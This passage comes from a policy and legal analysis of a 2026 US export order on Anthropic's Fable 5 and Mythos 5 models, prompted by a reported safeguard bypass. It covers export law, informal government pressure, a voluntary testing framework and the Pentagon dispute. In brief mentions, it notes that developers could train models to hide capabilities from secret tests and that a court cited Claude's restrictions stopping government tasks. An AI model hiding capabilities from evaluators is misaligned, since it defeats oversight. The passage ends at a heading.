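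Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS and who had joined some of the calls on 12 June, gave the government's fullest public account of the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. A White House official had earlier told Cai and Haslett that officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof".

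Kessler's account could be accurate even though the order came a day after Jassy's warning. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, and the NSA already wanted controls, so Jassy may only have affected the timing. But the government has not published its assessment, and the reference to CAISI fits poorly with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a specific weakness, but if Anthropic is right, the government's own testers did not think the original safeguards were generally weak.

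Part of the dispute is about which standard to apply. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, says the government could control a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do, or because it has a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 addresses the first standard. An administration official seemed to have the second in mind when he told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

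Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second approach, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. On that view, the government does not have to show that Amazon's examples were unusual, but it does need some reason to think the bypass could reach the capabilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous. Neither Kessler's testimony nor the published descriptions of Amazon's report gives one.

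### The report of Chinese access

On 13 June, Albergotti (2026) reported a different explanation in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. One source said the government had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, but did not identify the group or explain how it gained access. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

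The suspicion may have concerned a customer rather than an intruder. Some weeks before the order, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that were to get Mythos, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

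This looks like a disagreement over which ties make a customer military-linked or otherwise too risky, and the government had apparently settled it with a request before the order. The disagreement is also a poor explanation for the order's scope, because Albergotti's report was about the Mythos model Anthropic launched in April, while the order covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had been out for three days. Concern about China may well have made officials less willing to trust Anthropic's assurances, but only one anonymous source supports the claim that it directly caused the order.

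### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department controls dual-use exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS applies the Act through regulations, which define what an export is. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. The Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The regulations let BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

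This second kind of notice is called an is-informed letter. It binds only the company that receives it, takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has regularly used such letters to require licences for selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and keeps them private. The Anthropic letter was much broader, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

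The deemed-export rule brought foreigners inside the United States into the order. It covers technology and source code, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*. If a chip designer in Texas shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, for example, the company may need the same licence as if it had sent the design to India. The bureau's *Deemed Exports* page states that many of these licences involve scientific research, and that the rule exempts permanent residents and some people with protected status. The order therefore did not limit Fable 5 to US citizens, contrary to some early reports.

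The hardest part of the government's argument is showing that using Fable 5 involves a "release" of technology. Under the federal regulation *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), a company releases technology when inspecting an item reveals the technology to a foreign person, or when the company and a foreign person exchange it in speech or writing. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and reads an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and needs to run, stay on the provider's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that when BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

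The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also answered a similar question about cloud computing three times. In 2009 a company asked BIS whether renting out computing power over the internet was an export, and whether the provider had to ask about its customers' nationality. BIS decided that the service itself fell outside the regulations. According to DeButts (2014), providers do not have to police what customers do on their servers, but they remain responsible for what they know. In 2011 BIS added that a foreign technician does not receive a deemed export of customers' files merely by maintaining the servers.

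The third opinion addresses the case closest to Fable 5's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) was asked about an online shop whose customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, BIS concluded that the shop does not export the software to those customers, even if the software is subject to export control. Mayer Brown says that companies have widely relied on all three opinions, which were still on BIS's website when the order came out.

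The order's legal strength therefore varies with the kind of access.

| Situation | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| An Anthropic engineer on a work visa handles the model's weights | Probably, if the weights are controlled technology |
| A programmer in Toronto receives an answer that itself contains controlled technical information | Arguably, for that answer |
| A programmer in Toronto uses the model for ordinary work | Not on BIS's earlier reading |
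| A German student in Boston uses the model for ordinary work | Not on BIS's earlier reading, since nobody has released technology or source code to her |

### Arguments over the order's validity

The best argument for the order is that a model differs from the software covered by BIS's opinions. When a customer runs an engineering program in the cloud, the sensitive part stays on the server and only the customer's results come back. A frontier model's answer may itself be the sensitive part, such as working code for an attack. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds it arguable that such answers count as "technology", which the law defines as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. If Fable 5's safeguards could not reliably block such answers, Commerce might justify a ban on all foreign access as a precaution. Mayer Brown is otherwise sceptical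 but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for the finding of a military intelligence risk.

But Lutnick didn't make this argument in his letter. He named the two models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled items the models would help someone develop. *Harvard Law Review* also points out that answers nobody has asked for yet are at most potential access, which BIS does not count as a release.

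Commerce could argue instead that distillation makes access nearly equivalent to handing over the model, and cite Anthropic's own warnings. *Harvard Law Review* replies with an analogy to the deemed-export rule. That rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to something like the source code. The analogy is persuasive for a single subscriber but less so for a company that sends a model millions of prompts. However, an order aimed at that problem would not need to cover every foreigner with a chat account.

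The export lawyer Loveless (2026) defends the government's speed in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. This is a good argument for a short pause, but it weakens with each week the pause lasts, and it assumes that Commerce had the power to order one.

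Critics also say the order doesn't match the rule it cited. The rule concerns military intelligence services in a defined group of countries, but the order applied equally to a nurse in Norway. Commerce could argue that adversaries get American technology through third countries, as Chinese companies have done with subsidiaries in Singapore, but they can also get it through Americans, whom the order did not restrict.

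In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that BIS now lacks this power. The bill is modest evidence of what existing law means, because it has not become law and legislators sometimes pass bills to settle a doubt. But together with three opinions from BIS, it puts the burden on Commerce to explain what changed.

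Some other objections are less convincing. *Harvard Law Review* suggests that Fable 5 might qualify for an exception for published software, because anyone could subscribe. But if users never receive the model, it is hard to argue that Anthropic has published it. Another objection rests on free speech, because American courts have treated published code as protected expression. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He is probably right about ordinary users, but the government's position is much stronger for staff who handle the weights.

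### Questions from Congress

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military intelligence risk, the technical tests behind the decision and the names of the people who ran them. They asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had held those models to the same standard. They also asked when officials first told Anthropic of their concern, whether they showed it the facts and gave it a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade them to lift the order.

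The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the Export Control Reform Act's process for identifying emerging technologies, which involves other agencies and public notice. In July, Kessler testified that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters do not need the interagency review that licence applications go through. This answered only part of the members' question, which was about the process for identifying emerging technologies. Lutnick's letter had cited the section of the Act that contains that process.

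At the same hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked what authority could make the next AI company cooperate with a scheme that was supposed to be voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools" at its disposal to limit a model's spread. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress ought to examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

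### Nationality as a test for access

The shutdown was global because the order restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic could not reliably check in real time for its hundreds of millions of users. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, points out that users don't state their nationality when they open an account and can disguise their location with a cheap VPN. Checking location would not have been enough anyway, because the order also covered foreigners in San Francisco.

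Michael Volkov, a former federal prosecutor, blames Anthropic. He told Oninvest's *The Anthropic case* that the company should have foreseen the risk and built a system for identifying foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) likewise advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Volkov's criticism is fair as it applies to staff who handle weights, since deemed-export checks on employees are an old requirement, but it is mostly hindsight when applied to customers. BIS had told cloud providers for 17 years that they did not have to police use of their servers, and demanding a passport from every customer would also have carried legal risks.

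Better identity checks would have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, but nationality would still not have been a good test. The order allowed an American working for a Chinese arms company in Ohio to use the model, but not a Canadian programmer at an American firm. It did not stop an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. It also shut out people the government needed. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights could exclude the researchers who would have to fix the problem.

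The pump laboratory would also have lost access to Fable 5, because all its researchers were foreign nationals abroad. Proving what it worked on, or that it was separate from the aerospace department, would not have helped.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June in effect abandoned the nationality test for Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models. A French engineer at an approved American company could use it again, while an American at a company outside the annex could not get it from Anthropic. The government now judged organisations, as Anthropic already did when it chose Glasswing partners. An organisation can check its staff, control their accounts and answer for what they do, whereas a person's nationality does not show whether any of these safeguards are in place.

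### Contesting an order quickly

Anthropic had few useful ways to fight the order. It could have applied for licences, but an individual licence covers the transactions it names, and Anthropic could hardly list every foreign subscriber. Applications also normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, so licensing is slow even for a few customers.

Going to court would also have been difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Judges are also reluctant to overrule an urgent national security decision before they have seen the evidence. Anthropic had some basis for a constitutional argument, because it had received only a spoken account, while Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker, had won the right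 to see the Pentagon's unclassified evidence before a listing. But the government could have answered that an emergency left no time for this, and Anthropic would have had to obey the order in the meantime or risk prosecution.

Anthropic complied with the order, objected publicly and negotiated. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in statute and based on technical facts.

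The lawsuit came instead from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and has Canadian developers working from Canada. It sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it could never recover ground lost to competitors, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). That is a lawyer's language, and Anthropic's other models still worked, but Legion had no warning and nobody to appeal to.

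The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records. So no court has decided whether access to a model is an export. The government can often avoid a ruling this way. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal over export licences as moot after the State Department ended its policy of refusing the applicant. Courts make an exception when the government seems likely to repeat what it did, and Legion could have pointed to Lutnick's express right to reimpose the controls. But a small company has little reason to pay lawyers to argue this once its service is restored, and Anthropic, which had more at stake, had just promised to cooperate.

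## Formal consultation compared with informal pressure

Since June 2026, American providers have had good reason to talk to officials before they release a powerful model. Some of those talks are formal consultation, which follows a stated procedure, with defined roles and a recorded result. Others involve informal pressure, in which the government makes a request that has no legal force but, unlike advice the company can safely ignore, carries a stated or implied consequence for refusing.

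### Four marks of a formal process

Most real exchanges are partly formal. Four marks show how far one goes:

- a stated legal basis, so that the company can check whether officials have the power they are using
- evidence disclosed to the company, so that it can correct mistakes
- a recorded decision, so that a court or Congress can later find out what officials wanted and why
- a route of appeal to someone who did not make the decision

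An application for an export licence has all four, at least in part. If BIS intends to refuse, its regulations require it to give the applicant its reasons in as much detail as national security allows. The applicant then has 20 days to respond, and can appeal a refusal within the Commerce Department. The main weakness is that courts can review very little of this.

A company that only wants to know what the rules mean can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, as cloud companies did before 2014. BIS answers in writing, and its rules allow it 30 days to do so. The opinion does not commit BIS to granting a licence later.

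| Channel | Legal basis | Evidence disclosed | Recorded decision | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Yes | Reasons, minus anything secret | Yes | Yes, inside the department |
| Advisory opinion | Yes | Mostly the company's own facts | Yes | No, but the company can still apply for a licence |
| Voluntary framework | Varies | Varies | Often, but perhaps classified | Usually none |
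| Private phone call | Seldom | Whatever the official chooses to reveal | No | No |
| Public threat | Seldom | Seldom | The threat is on record, but there may be no decision | Only by suing |

A public threat is more hostile than a phone call but easier to challenge, because a judge can read it. An official letter can also lack some features of formal consultation. The June order on Fable 5 cited its legal basis, but Anthropic says it never received written evidence.

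### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce sent its order to Anthropic. The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". It does not define the term, but requires officials to develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials.

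The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that nobody outside government will get the usual chance to comment on the criteria. Officials have a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to hide what it can do. But they could still tell a company its own result, which the order allows "as appropriate".

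A developer that takes part can ask whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". A company that planned to release a model to its partners on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September. If the partners then tested the model for a month, the public would get it on 1 November.

Under the order, the developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. Before the order, Anthropic selected the organisations in Project Glasswing and OpenAI selected those in Daybreak, although Anthropic had shown the government its list. The order has no rule for resolving disagreements over a partner. Ropes & Gray expects the choice of partners to affect competition, because a bank with early access to the best model for finding software flaws gains an advantage over a bank without it.

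The same part of the order disclaims any intention to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to the section that contains it, the order elsewhere leaves agencies' existing powers intact, and nobody can enforce any of the order in court. Commerce could therefore use its export control powers against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. If officials turned the voluntary framework into a licence in practice, a company could not sue them for breaking the disclaimer.

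*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, also identifies weaknesses from the government's side. A major developer may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Federal systems holding details of every leading model would also attract spies.

### Gold Eagle

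The order also directed the Treasury to work with other agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI models can now find flaws faster than companies can fix them, and several defenders may waste effort on the same flaw. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which are real and decide which need fixing first.

The government launched it in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle, about two weeks after the deadline. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, working with open-source groups and infrastructure companies. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* described them as unnamed. The announcement did not mention approving anyone's access to a model.

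*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises for the clearinghouse overblown, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting a flaw in its own systems. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for money to run the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget year.

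### The August framework and the testing agreements

On 4 August officials went through the voluntary framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Forlini could not establish whether the text was final. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported two days later that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the framework.

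The public knows the framework's contents only through people who were briefed on them. It reportedly covers closed models (those that users cannot download) that are state of the art and present national security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither condition was clearly defined. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Several officials, not one agency, will review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees may have only limited access to it. Limited access could hinder the company's research, because AI companies use their unreleased models for that work.

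The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their developers therefore avoid a review, but some worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The framework also leaves out the Chinese models that most worry the US government, although a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over them anyway.

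Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules than Thierer does, complained that only the companies would know what was in the rulebook. The government could keep the tests in a classified annex and still publish the definitions, the timetable and each side's duties. Unless it does, a provider that wasn't at the meeting can't tell whether officials are treating it like its competitors.

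The Commerce Department has separate testing agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first, which gave government researchers access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these two agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results. Commerce added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The agreements set out who tests what. CAISI does the testing but has no decision to make under them, so there is nothing to appeal.

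By early December 2026, none of these arrangements had become a legal requirement. The order and the testing agreements give providers a way to raise questions with government, but the public has only press accounts of the framework meant to connect the two.

### When persuasion becomes coercion

American officials may criticise a company, argue with it and ask it for favours. The First Amendment bars them from using threats to suppress speech, including threats against a business that carries somebody else's speech. Three Supreme Court cases show how the Court distinguishes persuasion from unlawful threats.

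*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a commission that Rhode Island had created to protect young people from objectionable reading. The commission sent a book distributor lists of such titles, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. After a police officer visited to ask what he had done about the lists, the distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court found that this was a system of informal censorship, even though the commission could not ban anything and the state argued that it only gave advice. The Court reasoned that people do not lightly ignore a public officer's thinly veiled threats. It also objected that publishers got no notice or hearing before the commission listed their books, and no review by a judge. Safeguards like these separate formal consultation from informal pressure.

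In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a gun-rights group sued Maria Vullo, formerly New York's chief insurance regulator. It alleged that she had met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's, discussed breaches of insurance law, and offered to be lenient if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment by coercing insurers to punish the association's advocacy. The case was at an early stage, so the Court did not decide whether the allegations were true. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages.

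The third case shows how hard it can be to prove that pressure caused a company's decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over federal officials' demands that platforms remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court rejected the suit without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had begun removing such posts for their own reasons, and the users could not show that the officials had caused the removals they complained about or were likely to cause more.

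In *Vullo* the Court considered the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned any bad consequences. No single factor decides whether a message is coercive. A polite request may be coercive if the official can prosecute, and rudeness usually isn't coercive when the speaker has no power over the company.

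### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

In June 2026 OpenAI said it would limit new models to trusted partners to comply with government requests. Quartz reported that the company restricted GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, and agreed to do so only after officials pressed it to delay the release. The model debuted on 9 July.

In mid-July, CNBC went further and reported that Gold Eagle would have the White House approve which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* presented this as fact and said the Glasswing and Daybreak lists now needed government approval. The Next Web and Quartz both relied on the CNBC report, so their articles do not confirm each other. Quartz also described Fable 5 as still restricted, although it had returned two weeks earlier.

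The White House denied the report. An official said that the administration does not approve AI releases, that companies deal with it voluntarily, and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

Both accounts could be partly right. The executive order gives the government no power to approve a release or a customer, and the clearinghouse it describes is for software flaws, not customers. But the order also provides for joint selection of trusted partners, so government involvement in the lists was official policy, and the dispute is about whether a company could refuse.

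The evidence under the *Vullo* test is mixed. Nobody has published the words that officials used with OpenAI, and no report describes an explicit threat. The government's power is much clearer, since Commerce had just taken a competitor's strongest models offline and Kessler pointed to BIS's "tools" in July. On how companies understood these requests, sources at leading AI companies had told Axios in May that they needed to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". OpenAI would have needed to be very confident to treat a request in June as optional. The public evidence supports calling this informal pressure, but it is probably not enough to prove coercion in court.

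The First Amendment also may not apply at all, because a limit on who can use a model with strong hacking abilities is not obviously an attempt to silence anyone. The First Amendment argument would be much stronger if officials had removed a newspaper or a think tank from the list for criticism of the president. An ordinary customer would do better to argue that officials had used a power Congress never gave them.

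If an American bank had asked OpenAI for GPT-5.6 in June and been refused, it would have to show under *Murthy* that officials caused the refusal. This would be easier in one respect than it was for the social media users in that case, because officials who vet a short list decide on individual names. But OpenAI had its own safety reasons for a small launch, and without a record the bank could not tell whether officials had rejected it or OpenAI had never proposed it.

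### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved a private threat and public ones, and the record is unusually full because Anthropic sued. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how Claude could be both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

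Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then announced that defence contractors could not do business with Anthropic. The Pentagon wrote its four-page justification later, while one of its officials was still telling the company that a deal was "very close".

The Pentagon used two laws that a company has to challenge in different courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on the first law. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, without showing any urgency that would excuse this. The judge relied on *Vullo* to reject the argument that a contract dispute involves no protected speech. Hegseth's and Trump's posts were important evidence of their motive.

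On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law normally gives a company 30 days' notice and an opportunity to respond, according to Lawfare, but the Pentagon had acted at once, citing urgency, and the court accepted this. Deutscher (2026), in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*, quotes the majority as saying that restrictions in Claude had stopped it doing tasks for government users. The California court had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version.

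The second ruling left the Pentagon with a valid ban but did not overturn the first, because the two rulings concern different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argued that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

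Officials gave Anthropic inconsistent answers about its standing. In early September Lutnick said that the company had "done what we asked" and was back on the right side. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Pentagon official Emil Michael announced the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk. A company that satisfies one official informally has no assurance that another will accept the outcome.

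### Advice without an order

Universities face a problem similar to the providers'. They must decide whether a foreign partner has military links without access to secret intelligence. To help them, the British government created its Research Collaboration Advice Team in 2021, and the Dutch government opened its National Contact Point for Knowledge Security in January 2022.

Universities and research institutes can ask the Dutch service about matters such as a proposed partnership, a visiting researcher or a foreign grant. A government agency runs the service and can consult several ministries and the intelligence services. Neither the British nor the Dutch service has a legal deadline. A routine question may take days, while one that needs several ministries takes longer. The advice does not bind the institution, which makes the decision and remains responsible for it. Export control law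 still applies whatever the adviser recommends.

If the pump laboratory's university were Dutch, it could ask the service about the aerospace department's contract before the laboratory applied to a provider. The provider could not ask, because the service is for research institutions. A similar service for AI companies would let Anthropic describe a customer and learn whether the government had a known concern and, if so, whether it was limited to one department or whether a particular document would resolve it.

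Such a desk would have to avoid two problems. A provider loses little by refusing one laboratory, so it may treat any hint of doubt as an instruction to refuse. Companies also feel less free to ignore advice from an agency that can punish them. Britain reduces the second problem by putting its advisers in the science department, while a different department runs export licensing. An American desk inside BIS would not have that separation.

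### The channels compared

| Channel | Speed | Accuracy | Secrecy | Equal treatment | Reviewability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Weeks or months | Good, since several departments can check it | Good | Good, if officials apply the same rules to everyone | Moderate |
| Advisory opinion | About a month | Good on the law, but only as good as the company's facts | Moderate | Good if BIS publishes it | Moderate |
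| Advice service | Days or weeks | Good when the intelligence services contribute | Good | Moderate | Poor unless the desk keeps records |
| Voluntary framework | Up to 30 days under the 2026 order | Good if the testers are skilled | Good | Poor while the rules are secret | Poor |
| Private phone call | Minutes | Poor, because nobody checks the claims | Good until someone leaks | Poor | Very poor |
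| Public threat | Minutes | Poor | None | Poor | Moderate, through the courts |

These are judgements, and a badly run licensing office could be less accurate than a well-informed phone call. But the comparison suggests that speed is informality's only large advantage. Secrecy doesn't require informality, because a licensing office can keep a file confidential and a court can examine classified evidence in private. Informality also doesn't make officials more accurate, since a company that hears only a summary over the phone can't point out what they have misunderstood.

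### Speed in an emergency

Officials sometimes need a company to act before a hearing could be held. If the NSA learned that a foreign intelligence service was using a stolen account to attack a power grid, a phone call could have the account closed within minutes without revealing the source. Informal requests can also be much narrower than legal orders. Anthropic reportedly cut off a single telecommunications firm at the government's request, whereas the June order cut off everyone.

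This is a good reason to let officials call, and a provider that trusts the caller should usually act on a specific warning, but it does not justify leaving the matter there. American law already has ways to act immediately and explain soon afterwards. The attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a judge within seven days. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before the other side has heard about the case, and the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

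If the surveillance rule had applied to the June order on Fable 5, Commerce would have had to put its evidence before a judge by 19 June. A 14-day limit would have ended the order on 26 June unless someone had justified extending it, but neither rule would have delayed the shutdown.

Some companies would probably cooperate less if every call led to paperwork and perhaps a lawsuit, as defenders of informality may argue. But a short written note also protects a cooperative company, which can use it to show a suspended customer, or a later administration, that it acted on a government warning. The note also protects officials from the suspicion that they removed a customer for political reasons.

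Urgency is a weaker excuse for handling the partner lists informally. Choosing which banks and hospitals get a new model takes weeks of planning, and officials who have 30 days to review a model have time to write down why they objected to a customer. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling shows that a statute with a notice period gives little protection if an agency can declare an emergency and the court accepts the declaration, so a good emergency exception has to expire.

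### Proposed statutory procedures

Several proposals in Congress would replace these voluntary arrangements with law. The Congressional Research Service lists one bill that would require testing of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors it, told Nolan that this work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The executive order, by contrast, puts the director of the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered. Civilian officials would still need the NSA's knowledge of hacking, but they could publish more of their reasoning.

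In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading AI companies would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

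Both plans would give the government a clearer legal basis for dealing with dangerous models. But Amodei's concerns how companies train and test models, which would not settle what happens when an official wants a provider to drop a customer. A statute on access decisions could borrow from the emergency rules above:

1. An official states whether a message is advice, a request or an order, and confirms it in writing within a day.
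2. The provider receives a summary of the evidence within a week. A judge or a lawyer with security clearance sees the secret parts.
3. An emergency restriction expires after 14 days unless the agency renews it with reasons.
4. The provider and any customer who loses access can appeal to someone outside the agency.
5. The agency publishes how many requests and orders it issued each year, and how many it withdrew.

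These steps would take officials some time, mostly after they had acted. The customer's right of appeal is the most important step, because a provider under pressure may give up one customer rather than fight its regulator.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies to be regulated would shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because Amodei runs one of those companies, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had backed his earlier call for a slowdown. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can also easily pay for inspectors and lawyers that a start-up may not be able to afford.

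The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Testing and risk assessments could burden small developers unless a high threshold exempted them. The waiting period would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models and give their rivals time to catch up, so a leading company would have little reason to want it if its only aim were to stay ahead.

Capture is also a risk without legislation, and perhaps a greater one. In August a small group of companies heard the terms of a framework that their competitors could not read. The framework falls under an order that lets participating developers help choose who gets early access. A bill, by contrast, has to go through hearings where start-ups, customers and critics such as Sacks can object to its wording before it binds anyone.

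## Who should make each judgement

Better procedures would help providers and the government exchange evidence, but they would not settle who makes the final decision when the two disagree about a customer. There are four main options: the provider decides, the government decides, the government writes a rule that providers apply, or providers serve everyone they are not legally required to refuse.

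### Four answers and their supporters

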